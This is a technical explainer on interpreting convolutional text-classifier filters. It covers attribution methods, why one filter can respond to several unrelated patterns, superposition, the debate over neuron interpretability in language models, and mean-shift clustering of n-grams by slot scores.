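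A more basic objection is that high values may not be important at all. Madasu and Rao (2019), in *Sequential Learning of Convolutional Features for Effective Text Classification*, changed the pooling step to select each filter's second-highest value, then its third-highest, and so on. Accuracy rose and fell with no clear pattern, and they concluded that a value's size had no apparent link to its importance. But they probably trained a new network for each rule, in which case the filters could have adapted to whichever value the pooling selected. The result would then be weak evidence about a network trained with ordinary max pooling, where Jacovi and colleagues found that the low values could be discarded.

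### Networks with more layers

The procedure needs a linear layer that connects the pooled values directly to the output. With a hidden layer in between, no single weight connects a filter to a class, and the same filter may favour different classes in different texts. One solution is to calculate how much each pooled value contributes to a particular prediction and attribute that contribution to the n-gram that produced the value.

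Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze do this with layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts at the output and works backward, dividing the credit among each layer's inputs. Under the usual rule, an input's share is the amount it adds to a unit divided by the unit's total. This gives shares the wrong sign when the total is negative. If four inputs add −3, 2, 1 and −1, the total is −1, and the first input gets a share of +3 even though it lowered the result most. Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze instead divide by the sum of the absolute values, which is 7 here, so the first input's share is −0.43. An n-gram's contribution is the sum over all the filters that selected it.

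They then shorten the explanation by switching off filters, which means setting their pooled values to zero. A set of n-grams is sufficient if the prediction stays the same when they switch off every other n-gram that supports it. This test is demanding because the n-grams that count against the prediction stay on. An n-gram is necessary if switching off its filters changes the prediction.

Identifying necessary n-grams can expose a model's mistakes. One of their models labelled "Not frightening in the least and very realistic" as negative, and the necessary n-gram was "not". When they deleted that word, the prediction became positive. They blamed the small training set of 2,250 sentences.

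Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *SHAP values for Explaining CNN-based Text Classification Models*, use Shapley values from game theory. A pooled value's contribution is the average change in the output when it joins each possible group of the other pooled values. The method works with any layers above the pooling, although their Elec model had only a linear one. In one review, four of that model's 150 filters selected "extremely pleased". Merging these with overlapping n-grams gave "am extremely pleased with" a total contribution of 3.75, while the highest from a single filter was 0.67, so listing each filter separately would have badly understated the phrase's importance.

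Both methods show how much each accidental n-gram contributed, but neither removes them. The contributions can be surprising. In another review, "complained" counted in favour of a positive prediction. The Shapley values are also approximate, because Zhao and colleagues treat the pooled values as independent to keep the calculation manageable. Filters that select the same phrase are not independent, so some of the combinations in the average could never occur.

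Both methods require each pooled value to come from one n-gram, so they suit networks with a single convolutional layer and global max pooling. For networks with several convolutional layers, *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) gives a procedure for choosing which filters to examine. The procedure summarises each filter by its highest activation in a sequence, or by its relevance to each class. It then groups filters with similar scores and tests whether each group carries information about the real outcome that the rest of the layer lacks. If a group does, the procedure tests smaller groups within it, down to single filters where possible. It limits the chance of making even one false selection across all these tests.

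The meaning of a positive result depends on the score. A test on activations can select filters that carry information the network never uses, whereas a test on relevance scores looks for filters that the network uses and whose use is informative about the outcome.

In simulations with 32 filters, ranking them by average score selected at least one wrong filter in almost every run. Testing each filter on its own also failed when irrelevant motifs often appeared alongside relevant ones. Purity has the same weakness because it considers one filter at a time. The group-by-group test kept the rate of false selections near its 5% target.

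The procedure selected 112 of 352 filters across five layers of a network that predicts which DNA is accessible in 12 types of zebrafish cell. Many of the selected first-layer filters matched motifs of proteins with known roles in the relevant cells. The procedure does not set a threshold for individual n-grams. The test can also miss weak effects, so a filter it leaves out may still matter.

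## Why one filter can respond to several unrelated patterns

The n-grams that score above a filter's threshold can belong to more than one pattern. In their Yelp model, Jacovi and colleagues found a filter that accepted both emphatic praise, such as "was super intriguing", and phrases beginning with "go wrong", which reviewers mostly write after "can't" or "won't". Many researchers would call such a mixed filter polysemantic. A filter can mix patterns because it adds up its slot scores. Whether training removes the mixing depends on the data and the rest of the network.

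### Accepting two patterns means accepting a hybrid

In the log example, swapping the second events of *fail, login* and *login, delete* left the total of the two scores unchanged. For any four events A, B, C and D,

score(AB) + score(CD) = score(AD) + score(CB)

because both sides contain the same four slot scores and two copies of the bias. If AB and CD both reach a threshold t, the left side is at least 2t, so AD and CB cannot both fall below t. A filter that accepts AB and CD must therefore accept at least one hybrid of the two.

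Suppose a filter has no bias and a threshold of 2.5, and its slot scores are 3 for A and 0 for C in slot 1, and 0 for B and 3 for D in slot 2:

| N-gram | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Filter score | Reaches the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 3 | 0 | 3 | yes |
| CD | 0 | 3 | 3 | yes |
| AD | 3 | 3 | 6 | yes |
| CB | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |

The hybrid AD scores twice as high as either original pattern. If AD never occurs in the training data, training never penalises that score. The filter can then work perfectly on the training data and still respond more strongly to AD than to anything it was trained on.

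It is harder for one filter to detect two patterns when their hybrids also occur in the data and mean something else. "Very good" and "not bad" are praise, but their hybrids, "very bad" and "not good", are complaints. No choice of weights lets one filter accept both praise phrases and reject both complaints. Reviews contain all four phrases, so using a separate filter for each praise phrase can lower the training loss.

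The same reasoning applies to longer windows. If two n-grams differ in d slots, filling each of those slots from one n-gram or the other gives 2^d combinations, including the two originals. Each combination has a partner that makes the opposite choice in every slot, and their scores add up to the same total as the originals' scores. The originals form one pair, which leaves 2^(d−1) − 1 pairs of hybrids, and the filter must accept at least one hybrid from each pair. If the two patterns differ in every slot, a width-3 filter must accept at least 3 of the 6 hybrids, and a width-15 DNA filter must accept at least 16,383 of 32,766.

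A hybrid of two patterns can score higher than either one. Based on the slot scores that Jacovi and colleagues printed for the Yelp filter, "was super intriguing" scores 10.01 and "go wrong pairing" scores 9.74. Their hybrid "go wrong intriguing", which no reviewer is likely to write, would score 13.93. The false break-in pattern in the earlier logo example was the same kind of hybrid.

### Three effects that look like cancelling

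One match or event can seem to cancel another in three ways, and the log *read, fail, login, read, delete, login* contains an example of each. Before ReLU, its five windows scored −1.5, 3, −1, −0.5 and 0.5.

| Effect | Numbers from the log | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A negative slot score offsets a positive one in the same window | *login, read*: 1 − 1 | 0 before the bias, −1 after it |
| Windows with opposite signs offset each other under sum pooling | −1.5 + 3 − 1 − 0.5 + 0.5 | 0.5, although one window scores 3 |
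| A stronger match hides a weaker one under max pooling | *fail, login* at 3, *delete, login* at 0.5 | 3, with no trace of the 0.5 |

Researchers have observed the effect inside a single window in trained filters. In one Elec filter, "'m really pleased" scores 9.5 and "'m not pleased" scores 4.24. The slot score of "not" is −3.4, but a slot's zero point is arbitrary, so it is safer to say that "not" scores 5.26 less than "really" in that slot.

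Windows can offset each other only if negative scores reach the pooling step. If ReLU comes first, the log's sum is 3.5 and nothing offsets the strong match. Averaging has the same effect on a smaller scale, with the log's average at 0.1 without ReLU and 0.7 with it. If a filter scored "works well" as +3 and "broke down" as −3, the sum could usefully track the balance of praise and complaint, although a review with one of each would look the same as a review with neither. This follows from the arithmetic, and the filters that Jacovi and colleagues studied could not have shown it because they used max pooling.

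Hiding, by contrast, must happen in any max-pooled model whenever a text contains two matches of different strength, because pooling keeps only the higher score. This discards information, but it isn't really cancelling, since adding a stronger match never lowers the pooled value. If a mixed filter scores AB at 3 and CD at 4, a text with both gives 4, the same as a text with CD alone. The hidden match also plays no part in that filter's training on that text, because max pooling passes corrections back only to the window it selected.

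### When sharing a filter costs little

The Elec model with ten filters had to classify reviews of thousands of products, and far more than ten kinds of phrase are useful for that. A filter that detects two of them improves the predictions as long as the errors from sharing do less harm than leaving one out. A model with hundreds of filters gains less from sharing them.

The harm from mixing two patterns in one filter depends partly on how often they occur together. If each appears in 10% of texts, independently of the other, both appear in only 1%. Max pooling hides one of them in that 1% and does no harm in the rest. Mixing patterns that often appear together does more harm if the presence of both should make the model more confident than the presence of one.

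Sharing a filter also helps more if the patterns favour the same class, because the final layer multiplies the pooled value by the same weight whichever pattern produced it. Suppose AB indicates an attack, CD indicates normal use, and both score 3. With a weight of 1 for "alert", either pattern adds 3 to the alert score. A second filter that detects only CD could correct this with a weight of −2, so that CD contributes 3 − 6 = −3. But the model would then use two filters for two patterns, so sharing wouldn't reduce the number of filters. Patterns for the same class don't need to be equally strong evidence, since the filter can give the weaker one a lower score. With six classes instead of two, the patterns need to favour the same classes in similar proportions.

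Sharing filters among patterns does less harm if later layers can distinguish the patterns. Suppose pattern P activates filter 1, Q activates filter 2 and R activates both, always with a score of 3. The pooled values (p₁, p₂) are then (3, 0) for P, (0, 3) for Q and (3, 3) for R. A linear final layer has to give R the combined effect of P and Q. A hidden unit that computes ReLU(p₁ + p₂ − 3) lets the network treat R differently, because it outputs 3 for R and 0 for P and Q. Two filters can then represent three patterns, provided that P and Q rarely occur in the same sequence, since together they also produce (3, 3).

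### Superposition

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives a general theory of this kind of sharing. It defines superposition as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property of the input that the network can use, such as the presence of a particular n-gram.

Their toy network compresses a list of feature values x into a shorter list h = Wx, then approximates the original as ReLU(WᵀWx + b). In one experiment, x had five features of varying importance and h had two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept only the two most important. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

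The opposite pairs are easy to work out by hand. Store two features in one number, h = x₁ − x₂. The two outputs before ReLU are h and −h:

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | h | Rebuilt feature 1 | Rebuilt feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network makes an error only when both features are present. If each is present independently in 5% of inputs, both are present in one input in 400.

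Elhage and colleagues describe the choice as a balance between feature benefit and interference. When a single feature is active with a value of 1, the training loss has the form

Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i and Wᵢ is the direction that stores it. The first sum shrinks as the network stores more features. The second is interference, which is the amount by which one feature falsely appears as another. ReLU makes interference free whenever Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ is negative, so opposite directions work well and a negative bias can filter out small overlaps. Without ReLU, storing more features than dimensions never paid off.

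The network also tended to put features that never occurred together in opposite directions, and features that always occurred together at right angles, where they do not interfere. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) treats the problem as dividing a fixed number of dimensions among features. Each feature takes up some fraction of a dimension, and the fractions cannot add up to more than the number of dimensions.

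The theory needs two adjustments before it applies to filters. First, the compressed numbers in the toy network can be negative, but a filter's pooled value after ReLU cannot. A filter therefore can't store one pattern as a positive value and another as a negative one, so two patterns that share a filter must both score high. Second, the final layer of a one-layer text network is linear. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) show in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that when two sparse features share one dimension, a decoder with ReLU can recover both almost perfectly, but any linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. This means a one-layer classifier can't recover which pattern occurred from the shared filter alone, though it can still classify well if both patterns point to the same class.

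With those adjustments, superposition predicts that mixing will be common when filters are scarce and decline as a model gains more of them. The most important patterns should tend to have their own filters, and patterns that share a filter should seldom occur together. Retraining the model from a different random start should partly reproduce the groupings, because they depend on correlations in the data.

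Predictions about frequency are less consistent. In the experiments of Elhage and colleagues, rarer features shared dimensions more. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) found the opposite trend in a different toy network, where fewer neurons responded to a single feature and more responded to many as features became more frequent. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the first concerns how many features share dimensions and the second concerns how many neurons respond to one feature. Still, a pattern's frequency is a poor guide to whether it will have its own filter. The second study also found that the share of single-feature neurons was highest when there was one neuron per feature, so adding filters beyond that point may not keep raising the share that detect a single pattern.

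### Mixing by accident

A filter can also mix patterns when the network has enough filters to give each pattern its own. Lecomte and colleagues (2023), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, call this incidental polysemanticity and trace it to the network's random initial weights. By chance, one neuron may begin as the best match for two unrelated features, and training then strengthens both connections.

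Their toy network resembles the one for superposition, with an added penalty on the size of the weights. The penalty shrinks every weight at the same rate, while the benefit of representing a feature makes large weights grow faster than small ones. Each feature therefore ends up on a single neuron, usually the one where its weight was largest at the start. With m neurons, any two features have a 1 in m chance of starting on the same one. Their weights are equally likely to have the same sign or opposite signs. If the signs are the same, interference pushes one of the features off the neuron. If they are opposite, ReLU removes the interference and both features stay.

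With n features there are about n²/2 pairs, so this gives roughly n²/(4m) shared neurons. That is 64 for 256 features and 256 neurons, and still about 4 with 4,096 neurons, or 16 per feature. Experiments over this range matched the formula well. However, each training input contained only one feature, so sharing a neuron never caused an error. If features sometimes occurred together, sharing could cause errors, and training would probably reduce the number of shared neurons.

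The formula should not be applied directly to filters, because it relies on opposite signs surviving in the shared neuron. But the mechanism could work even more easily in filters. A new filter has random slot scores, so it may happen to score both AB and CD above most other n-grams. If both are evidence for the same class, training can raise both scores together without having to separate them.

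Someone could test the two accounts by retraining a model several times. If mixing is accidental, different random starts should put different patterns together, and doubling the number of filters should reduce mixing but not eliminate it. If mixing comes from a shortage of filters, a large enough model should have little of it, and which patterns share a filter should depend on how often they occur together in the data. Jacovi and colleagues did not report whether their larger models had less mixing than their smaller ones.

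Neither account covers every case. A network with two features and two neurons can store x₁ + x₂ in one neuron and x₁ − x₂ in the other. Both neurons respond to both features, even though there are enough neurons to give each feature its own. The features can still be recovered exactly, since half the sum of the two neurons is x₁ and half their difference is x₂. For this reason, *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, an essay on the two terms, treats polysemanticity as an observation and superposition as one possible explanation.

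Some filters also appear to mix patterns only because a word has several senses. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that inputs about different concepts may activate the same neuron because they contain the same word in different senses. This is unavoidable in a filter that takes its word embeddings from a table, because "crane" has the same vector whether it means the bird or the machine. If a filter's top n-grams cover both wildlife and construction, it may be detecting only the word "crane".

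### The dispute over neurons in language models

Most of the recent evidence on how common mixing is comes from neurons in language models. These neurons are the hidden units in a transformer's MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks, which alternate with the attention layers that move information between words. Until recently, many researchers considered them too mixed to interpret. In a 2023 study of a small model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and another study found that only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by its most generous measure.

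Both figures appear in Cammarata's October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which argues for the opposite view. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped find some of the best-known examples of polysemantic neurons. Each neuron has two "poles", one for positive activation and one for negative. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood.

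Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixing to neurons that start detecting related patterns as they learn. One neuron began by detecting "iy", then came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last patterns would think they were unrelated.

The essay's image experiments bear more directly on filters because InceptionV1, an early image network, is convolutional. Its last layer was a standard example of neurons that each respond to unrelated things. Cammarata retrained the network with later improvements to the architecture but the same size and training data, and found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. In smaller versions, neurons covered broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, instead of unrelated ones. This is evidence against a shortage of neurons causing the mixing in that network. But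 the neurons are in deep layers and respond to images, so the result doesn't show what a first-layer filter does with words or DNA letters.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), also at Goodfire, removed the weakest 92.2% of activations in the specialised MLP blocks of another Qwen model. The model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had either one function or one that mattered far more than the rest, but some were polysemantic. An earlier paper, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with MLP neurons as with sparse autoencoder features.

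In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic in November, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used a different kind of count, which considered what a neuron contributes to the model's output as well as what activates it. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was active for two unrelated prompts, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel, but it promoted the word "John" in both cases.

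These results are compatible with a lot of mixing in what activates a neuron. The 1% figure is a share of cases and concerns output, while Cammarata's 90% is a share of poles. Cammarata also warns that the 90% depends on how closely related two jobs must be to count as one, and on whether weak activations count. Looking only at strong activations in small samples put the share of neurons that were not arbitrary mixtures closer to 97%. Similarly, lowering a filter's threshold lets more kinds of n-gram pass.

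Critics have so far tested the sparsity claim more than the claim about single jobs. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each token to keep the rise in prediction error within 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. An explanation covering 286,000 neurons for one token is long even if every neuron has a clear meaning. The same group plans a labelling study to test the 90% figure. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, argues that how interpretable a neuron looks depends on the texts researchers use to study it.

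Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream, the shared vector that each layer reads and adds to, but not in the neurons. This is mainly because superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and because the residual stream needs compression much more. A filter bank is closer to the MLP neurons, since each filter applies its own weights and then a nonlinearity. But Linsefors's argument is about large transformers, and a text classifier with ten filters has far fewer units to work with.

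### Why the sign of an activation matters

A neuron in an MLP block contributes its activation multiplied by one fixed vector w, as Shone and Dunlap explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026). A positive activation therefore moves the residual stream in the direction of w, and a negative one moves it in the opposite direction. One neuron promotes "John" through its negative activations, but "John" doesn't appear in an automated description of when the neuron activates.

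A neuron that responds to one clear pattern with strong positive activations and another with strong negative activations can look like a random mixture when both are listed together. Reading the signs separately removes that confusion, but researchers are then counting poles (one sign of one neuron) instead of neurons. If 90% of poles have one main pattern and a neuron's two poles are independent, only 81% of neurons have one main pattern at each pole, and those two patterns may still differ.

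Large negative activations are possible because many current models use gated neurons, which multiply two weighted sums, g and u. The activation is SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU is a smooth variant of ReLU that lets small negative values through. This also frees the neuron from the hybrid identity. Suppose A sets g to 1 and C sets it to −1, while B sets u to 1 and D sets it to −1:

| Input | SiLU(g) | u | Activation |
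|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 0.73 | 1 | 0.73 |
| CD | −0.27 | −1 | 0.27 |
| AD | 0.73 | −1 | −0.73 |
| CB | −0.27 | 1 | −0.27 |

With a threshold of 0.2, the neuron accepts AB and CD and rejects both hybrids, which no ordinary filter can do. The hybrid AD also produces the neuron's strongest negative activation, so a reader who checks both signs would find it as a separate pattern.

A text filter with max pooling and ReLU passes no negative values to the next layer, so it has no negative patterns to interpret. Even without ReLU, max pooling would output a negative value only if every window in the text scored below zero. Both families in the Yelp filter have high positive scores, so splitting by sign would not separate them. Separate lists for positive and negative scores make sense for filters whose negative outputs reach the next layer, such as those with average pooling and no ReLU.

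Judging by output doesn't carry over well either. In a two-class model, every match on a given filter pushes the prediction towards the same class, and only the strength of the push varies. By that standard, the Yelp filter has a single function, because "was super intriguing" and "go wrong pairing" both make a positive prediction more likely. But someone predicting which reviews will activate the filter still needs to know about both.

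## Separating the patterns inside a mixed filter

Both families of n-grams in the Yelp filter score high, but in different slots. "Was super intriguing" gets most of its score from its last word, and "go wrong bringing" from its first two. Jacovi and colleagues used such differences to sort a filter's n-grams into groups. They also searched for near copies of high-scoring n-grams that fall below the threshold, to find the words that a filter rules out.

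### Clustering n-grams by their slot scores

The sorting procedure has four steps:

1. Run the filter over a corpus and keep the natural n-grams that reach its threshold.
2. Write each n-gram as its list of slot scores. For a filter of width 3, this turns every n-gram into a point in three-dimensional space.
3. Group nearby points with an algorithm called mean shift clustering.
4. Read the n-grams in each group, and take the group's centre as its typical slot pattern.

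For the Yelp filter, this produced two clusters, one with 83% of the n-grams and one with 17%. These are the top-scoring n-grams in each:

| N-gram | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Filter score | Cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| was super intriguing | 1.01 | 3.16 | 5.84 | 10.01 | 1 |
| am so grateful | 2.59 | 3.27 | 4.07 | 9.93 | 1 |
| overall very worth | 3.84 | 1.86 | 4.22 | 9.92 | 1 |
| also well worth | 1.83 | 3.06 | 4.22 | 9.11 | 1 |
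| - super compassionate | 0.51 | 3.17 | 5.01 | 8.69 | 1 |
| a well oiled | 0.75 | 3.06 | 4.84 | 8.65 | 1 |
| *centre of cluster 1* | 0.75 | 1.97 | 2.79 | 5.51 | |
| go wrong bringing | 3.97 | 4.12 | 1.81 | 9.90 | 2 |
| go wrong pairing | 3.97 | 4.12 | 1.65 | 9.74 | 2 |
| go wrong when | 3.97 | 4.12 | −0.40 | 7.69 | 2 |
| *centre of cluster 2* | 2.87 | 2.17 | 0.12 | 5.16 | |

Jacovi and colleagues describe the first slot pattern as low, medium, high and the second as high, high, low. Most n-grams in the first cluster consist of a filler word, an adverb that adds emphasis and a word of praise.

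The two patterns differ in wording but indicate the same class, because Yelp reviewers mostly write "go wrong" after a negation. The filter detects "go wrong" without the negation. N-grams with "not" or "n't" in slot 1 fall below its threshold, so in "can't go wrong pairing" the window "n't go wrong" fails and the next window, "go wrong pairing", passes. This works only because reviewers rarely use "go wrong" in any other way. A complaint such as "things go wrong when they get busy" contains "go wrong when", and the filter would count it as praise.

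"Go wrong" is also an incomplete label for the second cluster. Every n-gram that begins with those words scores 3.97 and 4.12 in the first two slots, but the cluster's centre is at 2.87 and 2.17. The cluster must contain many other n-grams with lower scores in those slots, and these don't appear in a list of the top few.

The arbitrary zero point of each slot doesn't affect the procedure. Adding a constant to all the scores in a slot moves every point by the same amount, so the distances between them stay the same.

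### How mean shift finds clusters

Mean shift treats the points as samples from a landscape of high and low density, and assigns one cluster to each peak. Carreira-Perpiñán (2015), in *A review of mean-shift algorithms for clustering*, describes the standard version. Start at one of the data points and call the current position x. Then move x to a weighted average of all the data points xₙ,

x ← Σ wₙxₙ / Σ wₙ, with wₙ = exp(−‖x − xₙ‖² / 2σ²)

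and repeat until x barely moves. Nearby points have larger weights, so each step leads towards a denser region. After doing this from every data point, put the points that arrived at the same peak in one cluster.

The user chooses only the bandwidth σ, not the number or shape of the clusters. The bandwidth sets how far away a point can be and still have much influence. A simpler version gives points within the bandwidth a weight of 1 and all others a weight of 0.

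The simpler version is easy to run by hand on the nine Yelp n-grams in the table. With a bandwidth of 2.3, start at "go wrong when". The other two "go wrong" n-grams are 2.05 and 2.21 away, so x moves to the average of the three, (3.97, 4.12, 1.02). Nothing else is within 2.3 of that position, so x stops there. The six praise n-grams all end up at another peak, (1.34, 3.14, 4.80). Other bandwidths give different clusters:

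| Bandwidth | Number of clusters | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | "overall very worth" and "go wrong when" are each alone, and the other praise n-grams form two clusters |
| 2.3 | 2 | praise and "go wrong" |
| 4 | 1 | all nine together |

Only the middle bandwidth reproduces the published grouping, and the nine points give no reason to choose it over the others. "Go wrong bringing" is closer to "am so grateful" (distance 2.78) than "was super intriguing" is to "overall very worth" (3.51). The full set of n-grams may have a clearer gap, but Jacovi and colleagues did not report their bandwidth or whether the two clusters remained when it changed.

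Software can choose a bandwidth automatically, but the choice needs checking. Their released code uses scikit-learn, a standard Python library. According to the documentation for *sklearn.cluster.estimate_bandwidth*, the bandwidth is a quantile of the distances between all pairs of points. The quantile is 0.3 by default, and 0.5 would give the median. But the documentation's own example gives 1.61 for six points whose median distance is 4.47. That result fits a different rule, which averages each point's distance to one of its near neighbours. On the nine Yelp n-grams, the quantile rule gives a bandwidth of about 2.1 and the neighbour rule gives about 0.8, which is small enough to produce six clusters.

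*A comparison of bandwidth selectors for mean shift clustering* (2013) tests several automatic rules for choosing the bandwidth by the clusters they produce. Carreira-Perpiñán warns that the bandwidth that best estimates the density may not give the best clusters, and recommends trying a range. For a filter, this would mean reporting how many clusters each bandwidth gives and trusting a split more if it persists over a wide range.

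By default, scikit-learn's *MeanShift* assigns points far from every peak to the nearest cluster. The percentages then add up to 100, but some members of a cluster may have little in common with the rest. An alternative setting labels the distant points as strays.

The procedure may work less well on DNA. Carreira-Perpiñán notes that in spaces with many dimensions, a tiny decrease in bandwidth can split one cluster into many. The text filters were two to four slots wide, while first-layer DNA filters often have 15 or more. A DNA slot also has only four possible scores, and mean shift assumes continuous values.

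In simple cases, though, clustering can separate patterns that a sequence logo merges. The logo for the earlier width-4 log filter combined two kinds of window into a sequence that suggested a break-in, although none had happened. All windows of one kind have slot scores of (2, 2, 0, 0), and all windows of the other kind have (0, 0, 2, 2). These points are 4 apart, so the simpler version of mean shift separates them at any bandwidth below 4.

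### When a cluster is not a separate meaning

N-grams with similar slot scores don't always have similar meanings. The closest pair in the first Yelp cluster is "- super compassionate" and "a well oiled", which are 0.31 apart. The first probably describes the staff, and the second how smoothly a place runs. "Overall very worth" and "also well worth" are 2.34 apart, although they mean nearly the same thing. The same phrase can also be in two clusters. For example, "works great" would be in two if a filter scored it highly both in slots 1 and 2 and in slots 2 and 3.

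The threshold can also split a single pattern into several clusters. Suppose every word scores either 3 or 0 in each slot of a width-3 filter, and the threshold is 6. The n-grams that pass have slot scores of (3, 3, 0), (3, 0, 3), (0, 3, 3) or (3, 3, 3), and clustering with a small bandwidth puts them in four clusters. But if the words that score 3 are all words of praise, the four clusters all represent the same pattern, "at least two words of praise".

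A comparison with random n-grams could detect this. One could pick the word for each slot at random, according to how often it occurs there in the data, and then cluster the random n-grams that pass the threshold. If the same clusters appear, they don't depend on which words occur together in real text.

Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg warn in the notes to their code that "clustering is not an exact science". They write that filters often detect several distinct families, but they print the clusters for only one filter and don't report how many filters were mixed. The Yelp example shows that a trained text filter can respond to two differently worded patterns, but not how common this is or whether one filter will mix patterns that favour different classes.

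### Finding the words that rule an n-gram out

The second procedure looks for negative n-grams, near copies of a high-scoring n-gram that fall below the threshold. Jacovi and colleagues started with the top n-grams in each cluster, changed one word at a time and kept the versions with the lowest scores. These are some of their results for an Elec filter that detects satisfied customers:

| N-gram | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Filter score | Score without the negative slot |
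|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 'm really pleased | 2.59 | 1.86 | 5.05 | 9.50 | |
| 'm not pleased | 2.59 | −3.40 | 5.05 | 4.24 | 7.64 |
| 'm really upset | 2.59 | 1.86 | −1.14 | 3.31 | 4.45 |
| is surprisingly good | 2.30 | 4.32 | 2.80 | 9.42 | |
| is probably good | 2.30 | −1.66 | 2.80 | 3.44 | 5.10 |
| am very satisfied | 2.01 | 2.17 | 5.09 | 9.26 | |
| not very satisfied | −2.60 | 2.17 | 5.09 | 4.66 | 7.26 |

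An n-gram can fall below the threshold for two reasons. In Case 1, it loses a word that contributed much of the score. "'M really upset" lacks the 5.05 points from "pleased", and its other words don't score enough to reach the threshold. In Case 2, the high-scoring words remain, but a word with a strongly negative score brings the total below the threshold. "'M not pleased" keeps "pleased", but "not" subtracts 3.40 points.

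To tell the cases apart, Jacovi and colleagues removed the negative slot score and checked whether the rest of the n-gram would pass the threshold. If it would, the negative word alone keeps the n-gram below the threshold, so the n-gram belongs to Case 2. The last column of the table shows the result.

Which n-grams count as Case 1 or Case 2 depends heavily on the threshold. For this filter, the threshold must be above 4.66, because "not very satisfied" falls below it, and no higher than 9.26, because "am very satisfied" passes. Jacovi and colleagues list 15 negative n-grams for the filter. Eleven of them would be Case 2 with a threshold of 5, but only three would be with a threshold of 7, all containing "not". Four, including "'m really upset", are Case 1 at any threshold in the possible range.

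The test also depends on the zero point, unlike the clustering. Adding 2 to every score in slot 2 and subtracting 2 from every score in slot 3 leaves all the filter scores unchanged. But the score of "not" rises to −1.40, and the score of "'m not pleased" without "not" falls from 7.64 to 5.64. At a threshold of 7, the same n-gram would switch from Case 2 to Case 1, even though the two models are equivalent.

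Replacing the negative word with an average one would solve this. If "'m ___ pleased" passes with the average slot 2 score for words in the corpus, then "not" scores unusually low in that slot and the n-gram is Case 2. Adding a constant to the slot raises the average and the score of "not" equally, so it can't affect the result.

Even with a better test, negative n-grams wouldn't be evidence that a filter is mixed. By definition, they differ from a high-scoring n-gram by one word, so they are always close to the filter's pattern. Some are negations ("not very satisfied"), some replace the key word with its opposite ("'m really upset") and some weaken the claim ("is probably good"). A filter that responds to "pleased" except after "not" has one fairly precise pattern. Negative slots can therefore make a filter more specific, unlike a second cluster, which may mean that the filter is less specific.

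Jacovi and colleagues propose combining the results into a profile of each filter that gives its class, its threshold, the purity at that threshold, the share of n-grams that pass it and a list of clusters. For each cluster, the profile lists the top n-grams, their slot scores and their lowest-scoring negative n-grams. The released code produces the clusters but not the negative n-grams.

### Later studies of text filters

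Two later publications repeat the finding that filters mix patterns, but neither retests it. Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen (2019), in *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP*, their report on the workshop where the study appeared, say that a single filter often detects several kinds of n-gram. *Model Explainability in Deep Learning Based Natural Language Processing* (2021) summarises the clustering as giving each filter a concrete identity.

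Zhao and colleagues came closer to disputing it. In their Elec model, one filter selected "great" in two different reviews, and another selected "horrible" in one review and "worse" in another. They concluded that filters tend to detect one type of meaning. But two selections per filter are too few to reveal a second pattern, especially one that accounts for only 17% of the n-grams. Their model also had 150 filters, compared with 10 or 50 in the earlier study, so fewer patterns may have had to share a filter.

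Zhao and colleagues also found near-duplicate filters, such as one that selected "'m waiting" and another that selected "'m waiting for". A model can use two filters for almost the same pattern, which is hard to explain if it has too few filters. Most pairs of filters, though, had fairly dissimilar weights.

Libovický (2019), in *Neural Networks as Explicit Word-Based Rules*, tested two readings of wide filters on IMDB film reviews. He listed the highest-scoring words for each slot and replaced the filters with yes-or-no rules. Under the "and" reading, a filter detects any n-gram that has a listed word in every slot. Under the "or" reading, each slot is a separate one-word detector. With filters one to three words wide, the original network was 87.2% accurate, the "and" rules 81.8% and the "or" rules 81.4%. With only one-word filters, where the two readings are the same, replacing the filters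 with rules lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points.

Libovický concluded that neither reading of the wider filters is entirely correct. This is consistent with slot patterns, in which only some slots must score high, but the rules also discard the size of each score. Accuracy rose to 86.0% when he trained a new linear classifier on the extracted features, so much of the loss came from how the rules combined the matches. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how many patterns each filter holds.

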